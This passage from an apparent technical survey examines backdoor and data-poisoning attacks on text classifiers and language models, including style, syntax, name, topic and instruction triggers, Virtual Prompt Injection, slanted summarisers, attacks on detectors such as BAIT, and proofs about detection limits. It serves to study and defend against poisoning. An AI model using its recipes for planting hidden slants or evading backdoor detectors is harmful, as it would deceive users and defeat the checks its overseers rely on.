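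A style trigger survives the loss of a word because the text's other signs of that style remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biblical style has five independent signs, each present in 40% of biblical texts and 2% of ordinary ones. A text with exactly three of the signs is (0.40/0.02)³ × (0.60/0.98)², or about 3,000, times as likely among biblical texts as among ordinary ones. If ONION deletes one of the three, the ratio falls to about 92, which is still strong evidence of biblical style. If the trigger is the word "cf", deleting that word removes all the evidence.

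The team attacked BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on SST-2, AG's News and a set of hateful posts. The attack success rate was between 90% and 98% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. ONION lowered this rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 67 points for rare-word triggers and 45 for a fixed-sentence trigger. The attack also reduced accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews, where the poisoned models scored two to three points lower than clean models.

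A style also has to be distinctive enough for a model to learn. The team trained BERT to tell rewritten sentences from originals, and it was right 94.7% of the time for the Bible style and 78.4% for the tweet style. As triggers, the Bible style reached an ASR of 94.7% and the tweet style 72.3%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that a style as distinct as the Bible's is also easier to spot as an outlier in the data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) presented a second attack of this type, and *ToxScreen* (2026) added youth slang to the list of styles.

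### How much of the success is due to the backdoor

Rewriting can distort a sentence's meaning. In one of the *Hidden Killer* examples, a documentary that was "fun" to watch became "funny". A classifier's errors on such sentences inflate the attack success rate (ASR).

Shen and colleagues measured this by giving the same rewritten texts to clean controls. The table shows how often BERT assigned the attacker's label.

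| Trigger and dataset | Clean control | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntactic, SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntactic, OLID | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Biblical style, hateful posts | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |

They give two reasons for the clean models' errors. Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data; by their measure, this was true of 21% of the SST-2 sentences rewritten as poetry. In others, the rewriting changed the meaning, so that a negative review became positive and the classifier correctly labels it positive.

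*Mind the Style of Text!* contains evidence for the same criticism. Its other half describes an attack without poisoning, which rewrites a text in the five styles up to 50 times until the classifier makes a mistake. This attack fooled BERT on 91% of SST-2 sentences. Annotators read 200 of the successful rewrites and found that only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. That share is probably higher among rewrites in general, because these had all fooled a model.

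Shen and colleagues' figures support the criticism for style triggers, but only weakly for syntactic triggers. The syntactic backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack success rate on OLID and about three-quarters of it on SST-2.

For style triggers, the difference between the poisoned and clean models' rates also slightly understates the attack's effect. If a clean model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of the texts, a backdoor can add at most 20 percentage points. On SST-2, the biblical trigger added 14.7 of those 20 points, so a backdoor was probably present. On the hateful posts, it added 1.1 of a possible 10.4 points, so an attacker who wanted to get such posts past the filter would have had almost no reason to poison the filter.

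Shen and colleagues report that a clean BERT assigned the target topic to 83% of biblical rewrites of AG's News articles on the other three topics. At that rate, BERT would mislabel about 62% of a test set with four equally common topics after one rewrite per article. This result is hard to accept because the attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* fooled BERT on only 58% of articles, even with up to 50 attempts per article. The two teams' rewrites or models must have differed.

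A defence that removed the backdoor from the SST-2 classifier would therefore only return it to the level of the clean control, which still misclassifies biblical prose four times out of five.

### Rewriting the input, or changing the training

If the trigger is in the sentence structure, a defender can rewrite every incoming text before the model processes it. *Hidden Killer* tested two versions of this defense on SST-2. The first translated each text into Chinese and back with Google Translate. On BERT, this cut the syntactic trigger's ASR only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell from 91% to 81%. The second forced every text into the common template S(NP)(VP)(.), which lowered the ASR to 62% but reduced accuracy to 79%. *Hidden Killer* calls both methods impractical because of the loss of accuracy.

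The backdoor accounts for only part of the remaining 62%, since about 25% of syntactic rewrites also made a clean model misclassify the text. A second rewrite probably does further damage.

Shen and colleagues' defence, Trigger Breaker, changes the training instead. It blends training examples together and shuffles their words, so that structure and style become less reliable clues to the label. For the biblical-style trigger on SST-2, it reduced the difference between the poisoned and the clean model from 14.7 points to 2.1, while ONION left it at 14.7.

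### CUBE looks for a second group under one label

In 2022 Cui and colleagues released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for testing attacks and defences on text under the same conditions. Besides success rates, it estimates the fluency of poisoned texts from their perplexity and number of grammatical errors, and uses a similarity score to estimate whether they have kept the meaning of the original. Researchers can therefore distinguish an attack that succeeds by producing nonsense from one that keeps the text fluent and close in meaning to the original.

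The same work proposed CUBE, a defence for people who have the training data. It does not inspect the wording at all:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the normal way, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains.
2. Run each training example through this model and record its representation, the list of numbers the model computes just before it chooses a label.
3. Compress each list to a few numbers, so that every example becomes a point in a small space, and group points that lie close together.
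4. For each label, keep the largest group and discard the rest.
5. Train a new model on the examples that remain.

The method relies on the poisoned model reaching the same label in two ways. It labels one review positive because the writer liked the film and another because the clause order or style matches the trigger, and the two sets of examples tend to form separate groups. *Hidden Killer* offers some support for this, since a simple classifier trained on the representations of its frozen, poisoned models could tell rewritten from original sentences 97% of the time for BERT and 78% for an LSTM. Representations separate the poisoned examples more clearly in models that have learned the trigger better.

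Cui and colleagues tested CUBE against rare words, fixed sentences, syntactic triggers and style triggers. CUBE depends less on the trigger's form than on whether the poisoned examples resemble one another inside the model. It should therefore work best on distinctive triggers, such as the Bible's style, and less well on the style of tweets, which BERT had trouble distinguishing from ordinary reviews.

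Keeping the largest group fails if that group is the poisoned one. If a dataset has four equally common news topics and 20% of its articles are poisoned, drawn evenly from all four, then the clean articles on each topic make up 80%/4 = 20% of the data, the same share as the poisoned articles under the target label. At a poison rate of 30%, poisoned articles under that label outnumber clean ones by 30 to 17.5, and CUBE would discard the clean group. A dishonest data vendor could supply that much of a dataset, though an outsider hardly could. CUBE can also discard unusual clean examples, and it doesn't help someone who has only a downloaded model.

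### Style triggers in generative models

The early experiments used small classifiers and clumsy rewriting software. Large language models rewrite more fluently. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (April 2026), Wei, Fan and colleagues used one to produce six styles: Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, informal, legal, and "structure", which sets out a request as a series of steps. In their scenario, an assistant handles a company's emails and support tickets. When an outsider sends a message in the trigger style, the assistant adds a sentence promoting a website to its reply.

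They tried to detect these triggers with ONION and BAIT. BAIT searches the finished model for the payload rather than the trigger, by looking for text that the model produces with unusual consistency in response to ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Texts flagged by ONION | Models in which BAIT found the payload |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 1.5–3% | – |
| Rare word | 78.5–83% | 32 of 40 |
| Fixed sentence | 8–10% | 38 of 40 |
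| Bible | 0% | 33 of 40 |
| Poetry | 0–6.5% | 39 of 40 |
| Informal | 1.5–11% | 39 of 40 |
| Legal | 0–0.5% | 37 of 40 |
| Structure | 0–1% | 37 of 40 |

ONION flagged biblical messages less often than clean ones. BAIT found the payload behind style triggers at least as often as behind the rare word, as expected, since its search doesn't use the trigger. But BAIT depends on the payload being a fixed piece of text, and an attacker can interfere with the search. After the team altered its training data to mislead BAIT, detection across all triggers fell from 329 of 360 models to 115. BAIT also wrongly flagged a clean model because it identified the standard opening line of a web page as a payload.

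Perplexity may still help if the defender also looks for unusually low values. On one of the two datasets, average perplexity was 19.1 for clean requests and 10.8 for "structure" requests. Text from a language model can be suspiciously smooth, and *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* similarly remarks on the perfectly formed sentences and lack of errors in such text. However, the averages do not show how much the two groups overlap, and more and more honest users also write with language models.

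### Comments and structure in program code

Researchers can directly compare fixed-text and structural triggers in program code. A preprint posted in July 2026 describes 61 poisoned versions of CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python, although the configurations it lists add up to 51. Three of the eight triggers were typical programmer comments, such as "# perf: cache-optimized". The other five changed the code itself: renaming a variable, renaming a function, replacing a number with a sum (2 becomes 1+1), adding a check that always passes, and adding a block that never runs.

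The preprint calls the comments "semantic", but each is a fixed string and therefore lexical.

| At a poison rate of 5% | Comments | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 91% | 31% |
| False trigger rate | 2% | 17.5% |
| Average rate of the payload meant for that trigger | 89.3% | 29.2% |
| Average rate of a payload meant for another trigger | 0.33% | 23.4% |

These models had learned all the triggers of one type at once, and the five code changes interfered with one another. With a separate model for each change, the ASR rose to between 40% and 67%. But the separate models also reacted to changes that were not in their training data. The model trained on sums produced the payload in 45% of cases with its own trigger and in 45% to 49% with the other four. It had apparently learned to respond to odd-looking code in general.

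This would help defenders, because almost any strange piece of code would then expose the backdoor. The evidence is weaker than the preprint suggests. Four of the five code changes insert the same text every time, so they are partly lexical and the comparison does not fully separate wording from structure. The preprint assumes that these models rarely produce the payload on unaltered code but gives no rate for them, and the rate was 17.5% in the models with all five triggers. It also presents the model trained on renamed functions as an exception with a precise trigger, but that model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in this test, so its backdoor barely worked.

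The comment triggers were not perfectly precise either. When the same remark was written as a full English sentence the models had never seen, they still produced the payload in 14.5% to 22% of cases.

### People who write that way

People rarely type "cf" by accident, but many begin a sentence with "when" or write in a legal style, so they can activate a structure or style trigger unintentionally. The clause-first template was almost absent from the film reviews in SST-2, but it is natural in a support message, such as "When I open the app, it crashes." If 5% of the sentences in such messages had this form, a ten-sentence message would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one.

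Wei and colleagues found that this can depend heavily on where a model is used. With the legal trigger, one model based on LLaMA-3.1 produced the payload on 13% of general requests that lacked the trigger, but on 73.5% of ordinary support tickets. Tickets are often formal, so their style may have been close enough to legal prose to set off the payload. Testing that model on ten real tickets would produce the advertisement about seven times on average. The biblical trigger was far more precise, and none of the four models tested produced the payload on more than 2.5% of tickets.

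A backdoor triggered by a common style is easier to find by ordinary testing, provided the test text resembles what the model will receive in use. A defender can also group past inputs by sentence template with a parser, or by style with a classifier, and check whether errors are concentrated in one group. Such a backdoor affects people who happen to write in that style. Blocking it is harder than blocking a rare trigger word such as "cf", because a filter against legal prose would also reject customers who write formally.

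## Names, topics and instructions, 2021–2023

A trigger like "cf" rarely occurs in a normal prompt, so somebody has to insert it. When the trigger is the name of a politician or a popular product, victims activate the payload themselves by mentioning it in the normal course of use, so the attacker needs no access to the model or its input after training.

Filters such as ONION flag out-of-place words, so they do not catch a name that fits the question. But names are much more common in ordinary text than rare-word triggers, so testers will encounter the trigger far more often. Attackers can respond by hiding the poisoned examples better or by choosing a payload that looks like an ordinary opinion.

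A name is a lexical trigger if the backdoor reacts to one fixed string. Most early experiments used fixed strings. Triggers that cover a whole topic, however the user words it, followed in 2023.

### Poisoned examples that never mention the name

A defender who suspects that someone has planted a slant about a film can search the training data for its title. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that this search can find nothing. Their goal was to make a sentiment classifier label any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. A simple attack adds harsh sentences about the film to the training data and labels them "positive". In the concealed version, the added sentences share no token with the title, such as "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time".

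The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. If P is the set of poisoned examples, the victim's training finds the parameters

θ\*(P) = argmin L\_train(clean data ∪ P; θ),

and the attacker looks for the P that minimises L\_adv(θ\*(P)). This second loss is low when the trained model gives the wrong label to sentences that contain the title. An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate P. Wallace and colleagues instead estimated the effect of a single training step, and used the estimate to replace words one by one until nothing of the title was left.

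They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested each trigger phrase on 100 negative sentences. Fifty poisoned examples that contained the phrase gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for all three phrases. Fifty concealed examples gave an ASR of 49% for the Bond title. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any experiment.

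Text generation was harder to control. A language model trained on 150 concealed examples produced something negative in nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone". The team got a German-to-English model to translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" in over 40% of test sentences, but only after allowing the word "coffee" in the poisoned examples.

It isn't clear why the nonsense sentences work. The model may represent them much as it represents sentences about the film, but many of them were further from those sentences than ordinary training examples were. It is easier to explain why some models in *ToxScreen* reacted to "Joe Biden" without having seen that name, since their training data referred to him in other ways.

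Concealed poisoned examples are often gibberish, so Wallace and colleagues searched for them by ranking 6,970 training sentences by perplexity and reading the strangest first. After 622 sentences (9%), they had found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, where a random selection would have contained four or five. The method did no better because film reviewers also write strange sentences. They also ranked the training examples by how close their representations inside the model were to that of a misclassified sentence containing the trigger. This ranking found 42 of the 50 after 1,555 sentences (22%), but a defender can use it only after noticing the errors and working out which phrase causes them.

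### Why correct labels defeat a check for wrong ones

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) applied the attack to models that follow written instructions. Developers fine-tune such a model on many tasks at once, often with examples from outside contributors, so that it can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. The team wanted to know whether a backdoor would also work on new tasks.

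They trained versions of Tk-Instruct, an open model of this type, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. They poisoned five of the datasets, then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond. With 100 mislabeled poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

The team then repeated the attack, adding only positive texts with correct labels. The attack success rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400.

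Checking each label against its text does not reveal this poisoning, because the labels are correct. A reviewer would have no reason to change the label "positive" on a mildly favourable sentence about James Bond, and relabelling the whole dataset would produce the same labels. The poisoning is visible only across examples. If the name occurs in 100 texts and all 100 are positive, it predicts the label perfectly. A defender can count labels for each name, but a well-liked film would produce similar counts. Whether anyone can tell a planted association from a real one is a theoretical question.

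Correct labels also make the attack weaker. A model trained on a hostile text labelled "positive" has to learn that the name outweighs everything else in the text. If the text is favourable, its other words already explain the label, so the model learns a weaker link between the name and the label. Wan and colleagues compensated by picking borderline texts that another model tended to misjudge.

Defenders can look for poisoned data among the examples with a high loss, which are those that a model fits poorly. In a test with wrong labels, removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss took out half of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the ASR fell from 92.8% to 35.2% and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. The team measured the loss after two passes through the data. But after six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have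 required discarding 53.2% of the data.

Stopping training early worked even better against the backdoor. After two passes the ASR was only 21.4%, but accuracy was 4.5 points lower. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor would have to accept that loss on every model as a precaution.

Wan and colleagues found mixed evidence for their warning that larger models are easier to poison. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the attack success rate was 24.8% for the model with 770 million parameters and 55.6% for the one with 3 billion. In a separate attack, meant to make the model fail at any task whose input mentioned the trigger, the smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.

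### The instruction as the trigger

A model of this kind receives a description of the task, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", along with the text. In two papers from 2023, the trigger was the wording of that description.

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues changed the instructions but did not change the responses. Some of the rewritten instructions were in biblical style and some had a rare sentence structure, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). By the definitions used here, these are style and syntactic triggers placed in the instruction. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* introduced ProAttack, which combines an instruction trigger with correct labels. The attacker uses the trigger instruction only with examples that truly belong to the target class, and doesn't need to insert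 any words into the examples themselves.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. If 100 of the positive reviews come with one wording of the instruction and the other 900 reviews with another, the first wording always appears with a positive label and the second does so only 44% of the time (400 out of 900). All the labels are correct and the text of the reviews is unchanged. In a dataset this simple, a table of labels by wording would show the pattern. It would be much harder to spot in a collection that pools hundreds of tasks, where many wordings are rare and some appear with only one answer for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

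An application's developer usually writes the task description into the software, so ordinary users rarely supply an instruction trigger. If the developer adopts the attacker's wording, every request to that application contains the trigger. The trigger may never occur in other applications, so a test of the model without the developer's instructions could easily miss it.

### Summaries with a slant

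Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, chose tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising the news, where manipulation is harder to spot than when a classifier labels a hostile review positive. Their model summarises most articles normally but writes a favourable summary if the article mentions a chosen name. With the trigger present, its summary of a BBC story about an escaped lion kept the facts right and changed only the tone: "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa."

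Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training process and used a separate classifier to score the sentiment of the summariser's output as it learned. For articles with the trigger, training pushed the summariser towards positive sentiment as well as towards the human-written summary. For all other articles, it penalised positive sentiment. With the trigger "Bolshevik", the share of positive summaries rose from 41% to 65%, while it stayed at 40% for articles without the trigger. Overlap with human-written summaries, measured by the standard ROUGE-1 score, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

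The researchers tried fifteen other words and names, from "Twitter" and "Prime Minister" to invented people. The share of positive summaries was near 51% in about half of the cases and near 69% in most of the others, with no clear relation to how common the name was. Rare tokens had a large advantage in older attacks, where the attacker could add only a few examples. Here the attackers added a copy of every training article with the trigger inserted, so even a common name occurred mostly in slanted examples.

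An attacker who can only supply data is less effective. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added nearly 80,000 slanted summaries to a clean dataset of 204,000, for a poison rate of 28%, and trained a new model on the combined data. The share of positive summaries rose only modestly, to 54%.

Their proposed defence needs only the ability to query the model. The defender makes a list of names that someone might want to promote or attack, inserts each into a set of test articles, and measures how much the summaries change on average. If x is the average change for one name, M the median over all names and MAD the median distance from M, the defence flags a name when

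(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24.

If the median change were 0.20 and the median absolute deviation 0.02, the defence would flag any name that changes the summaries by more than about 0.27. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested it on three slanted models, using the names of 40 large companies, and it correctly picked out "Twitter" each time.

"Facebook" also scored high, although it wasn't the trigger, so defenders may be able to detect an attack even if their list contains only a closely related name. But the threshold is loose. If the changes followed a normal distribution, each name would have a 1.25% probability of exceeding it by chance, and a clean model would have about a 40% probability of at least one flag among 40 names. The test also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process all the articles again for each name.

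### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted a slant on a topic using nothing but a small amount of training data. The attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." For a question x, the poisoned model M should then behave as follows:

- if x is about the topic, M(x) is the answer to x with p added to it;
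- otherwise, M(x) is the normal answer to x.

The user never sees the hidden instruction p, and the training data doesn't contain it. Yan and colleagues had one language model write varied questions about the topic and another answer them with p attached. They then removed p and kept the questions with the slanted answers. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer as if p were attached. The questions share a subject but no fixed wording, so the trigger is semantic.

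The researchers poisoned Alpaca, an early open chatbot that another group had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on 52,000 examples. The main experiments used 520 poisoned examples, a poison rate of 1%. For comparison, the researchers trained a clean model on the same questions with honest answers. They used ChatGPT to judge the tone of the answers to 200 new questions per topic.

| Planted slant | Clean control | Clean control, told openly to slant | Poisoned model |
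|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | 0.5% | 8.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 4% | 29.5% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative | 8.5% | 26.5% | 32% |
| Biden, positive | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| OpenAI, positive | 86.5% | 96.5% | 97% |
| Abortion, positive | 34.5% | 61.5% | 73% |

For negative slants, the poisoned model's answers were more negative than those of a clean model given the instruction in plain words. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to turn negative because Llama's training data already contained so much about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject.

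With only 26 poisoned examples, or one in 2,000, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 examples the share was 40%. It did not rise further beyond 520 examples. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for a slant. All these figures may be somewhat higher than in real use, because the same procedure generated the training and test questions, and actual users may ask about Biden in other ways.

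Larger models were not better protected against the poisoning. In another set of models, fine-tuned with a method that needs less compute, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% with 65 billion.

The slant lowered the quality of the answers about Biden. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers about him 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original Alpaca, although its answers to general questions were about as good as before. Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

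A tester who suspects the right topic can detect the poisoning with few questions. If 40% of the answers about Biden are negative and a clean model gives almost none, ten questions will produce at least one negative answer more than 99% of the time. For abortion, 50 questions would yield about 16 negative answers from the poisoned model and four or five from the control, which is still a clear difference.

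A second payload, a harmless line of code that prints "pwned!", was easier to recognise. The model was supposed to insert it when asked for Python code, and did so in 39.6% of its answers to a standard set of programming problems. "Python" occurs in nearly 4% of the rounds in WildChat. If all of those were requests for code, about 1.6% of a chatbot's answers would contain the line, and a tester who read 300 random answers would almost certainly see it.

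### How far the slant spreads

Yan and colleagues also tested nine related topics for each target, again with about 200 questions per topic. The poisoning had little effect on these topics. With Biden as the target, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5% and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. With OpenAI as the target, negative answers about its competitor DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, the largest increase for any related topic. With abortion as the target, negative answers about euthanasia rose from 7.3% to 10.2%. In the Python experiment, the planted line appeared in 3% of answers to questions about Java.

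The slant probably leaks a little to similar topics. Each of these increases could be chance on its own, and even the one for DeepMind is less than two standard errors. But for all three targets, the largest increase was in the topic that Yan and colleagues had measured as most similar to the target. If the increases were random, that would happen about once in 729 attempts (9³). *ToxScreen* also found leakage from one politician to others. An attacker could reduce the leakage by adding honest examples about the similar topics.

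Adding clean training examples about the target weakens the backdoor. With 260 poisoned examples about Biden and no extra clean ones, 44.5% of the answers were negative. Adding 130 clean examples reduced this to 29%, adding 260 reduced it to 21.5%, and adding 520 reduced it to 13%. A developer can add clean examples about Python, but can hardly do so for every person and controversy that an attacker might pick.

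### Filtering the training data by quality

The hidden instruction is missing from the poisoned examples, so their questions and answers don't quite match. To exploit this mismatch as a defence, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and kept only those above a threshold, which left about 9,200 of the 52,000. Most of the team had helped develop this method for improving training data.

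They report the poison rate before and after filtering. The number of poisoned examples that survived follows from those rates:

| Planted payload | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 3 | 1% |
| Python line | 6 | 1% |
| OpenAI, positive | 12 | 2% |
| Biden, negative | 14 | 3% |
| Abortion, negative | 64 | 12% |
| Abortion, positive | 83 | 16% |
| Biden, positive | 106 | 20% |

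The filter kept about 18% of the ordinary examples, so it was very good at finding the first four payloads. After retraining, the model produced these no more often than a clean model did. The filter did no better on praise of Biden than deleting examples at random. The original Alpaca was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so a slightly warmer answer is still a good one.

The filter can miss a mild slant because each example is acceptable by itself, much as a check for wrong labels misses correctly labelled poison. Some of the poisoned examples that pass the filter may also be harmless. After filtering, the effect disappeared even though 14 negative examples about Biden remained, making up 0.15% of the data. Before filtering, a poison rate of 0.1% had been enough to make 40% of the answers negative. Either 14 examples are too few whatever their share, or the slant barely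 showed in the ones that remained.

Yan and colleagues also tried to counter the poisoning after training by adding a request for accurate and unbiased answers to every prompt. This made almost no difference to Alpaca's slants. In GPT-3.5, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

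### Topics compared with fixed tokens

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das and colleagues tested whether fixed tokens or topics work better as triggers for a planted bias. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with two fixed-token attacks, the Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) and EmbedX, and three topic attacks. The topic attacks were Virtual Prompt Injection, plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

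These are the averages over the three topics for negative slants, in the basic version of each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Source of the training answers | 5% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Fixed tokens | Llama-2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Fixed tokens | Llama-2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
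| SFT | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective for negative slants, but the table supports this only weakly. The most effective attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, was also the only one trained on answers from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Das and colleagues think this explains its lead. SFT, the closest thing to the same attack without GPT-4, had practically no effect at poison rates of 5% and 50%. It worked only when all of the training data was poisoned. The model then had no clean examples from which to learn when not to be negative, so it may have become generally hostile rather than backdoored. A false trigger rate would distinguish the two, but it isn't among the four measures used in the comparison.

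The DPO average at 5% depends on a single score of 0.61 for Biden. The model that produced this score answered 21% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original Llama-2 scored 46%, and guessing would give about 25%. The training had evidently damaged the model, and a victim who ran any standard test would notice.

Positive slants hardly worked with either kind of trigger. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 without a backdoor. Llama-2's responses on all three topics were already positive, which left little room to make them more so. Yan and colleagues had more success making Alpaca positive about abortion, where the clean control scored 34.5%.

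CROW, one of two defences the team also tried on these models, fine-tunes the suspect model to smooth its activations. It weakened most of the backdoors, but output under Virtual Prompt Injection stayed clearly negative, and the models lost a good deal of their general knowledge. In some cases CROW made a model with a planted positive slant more negative than the original Llama-2.

CleanGen, which checks the suspect model's words against a trusted reference model, brought both kinds of backdoor closer to the original level with little or no loss of knowledge, but it requires running two models at once. The test was also the best case for CleanGen, because the reference was the Llama-2 model the attackers had started from. A defender who has that model and trusts it could use it instead. A defender who wants the suspect model for abilities the original lacks would need a different reference,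 and these experiments did not test CleanGen with one.

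## What can be proved about detecting triggers, 2022–2024

Each defence described so far relies on some property of the attack. ONION relies on the trigger containing a word that doesn't fit, clustering defences such as CUBE on the model representing poisoned examples similarly, and label checks on the poisoned examples being mislabelled. Researchers kept finding attacks that lacked these properties. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to prove what any possible detector could achieve. Their conclusions about detection range from impossible to possible with near certainty, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do.

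### Twenty reviews of one chef

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 restaurant reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Twenty reviews mention the same chef, and all twenty are negative. If the chef's name were unrelated to whether a review was positive or negative, this would happen about one time in a million (0.5²⁰), so the association is almost certainly not chance. But the reviews may be negative because the chef cooks badly, or because a rival wrote them to turn a classifier against him.

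Both histories can produce the same 1,000 texts and labels. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The defender needs outside information, such as who posted the reviews and when, or what people write about the chef on other sites.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger cannot be told from a natural feature. They give two examples with images. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when someone added a hat to it. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could still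 make a classifier label it "tennis ball", so an attacker can use the ball as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

A defender can easily supply the missing assumption for a rare-word trigger. The word "cf" is not a natural sign of a good film, so a defender who finds it in 100 reviews, all positive, can safely delete them. But a topic trigger usually has a plausible innocent explanation, as did the correctly labelled James Bond reviews that Wan and colleagues used as poison.

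### Looking for the strongest feature

Since every defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues proposed an assumption tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g\_φ(k) be the average score that models give to the labelled class on examples with the feature, when k other examples with it were in the training data. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

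s\_φ(k) = g\_φ(k + 1) − g\_φ(k).

The assumption compares the trigger only with features that occur in the same number of training examples, because the effect of one more example depends on how many there already are. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more photograph with sky in it changes little. A working backdoor has almost no effect with no poisoned examples in the training data and a large effect with all of them, so its strength, meaning the effect of adding one more example, must be high at some point in between. If a natural feature with equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one.

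Their detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and record each model's score on each training example.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts this score from the other examples in the subset. The formula's weights estimate how much each example influences the result on another.
3. Search for groups of examples that raise the scores of their own members the most.
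4. Remove the examples that turn up most often in such groups, and train a new model on the rest.

The team tested the detector on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the team removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training examples (20% in one version), accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight versions. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence that clusters activations did much worse, and left accuracy on triggered images at 20% in the first version.

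The assumption initially failed in one version, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the data contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data fixed this. But the team could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

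All the tests of the detector used images, and each version required training 100,000 models, which is infeasible for large language models. On text, the method would probably work best against a rare-word trigger with false labels, and less well against a topic trigger with correct labels, which has a weaker effect on the model. In the restaurant data, the chef's name could well be the strongest feature that any twenty reviews share. The detector would then remove those reviews whoever wrote them, including any accurate evidence that the chef is bad.

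### Every detector fails on some data

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. The attacker replaces part of the training data, the victim trains a model by a standard method, and the defender has to decide whether the data contained poison. The defender has the full training set and knows exactly how clean examples are distributed, which is more than any real defender would have. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than random guessing.

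If the number of possible examples is a finite number X, the training set must contain at least about

√(β · X · ln(1/2α))

examples before a detector's error rate can be as low as α for every attack. Here β says how much the poisoned examples may overlap with the clean ones. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-word texts. Even if β is only 1% and the defender accepts an error rate of 10%, the training set would need about 3 × 10²¹ texts.

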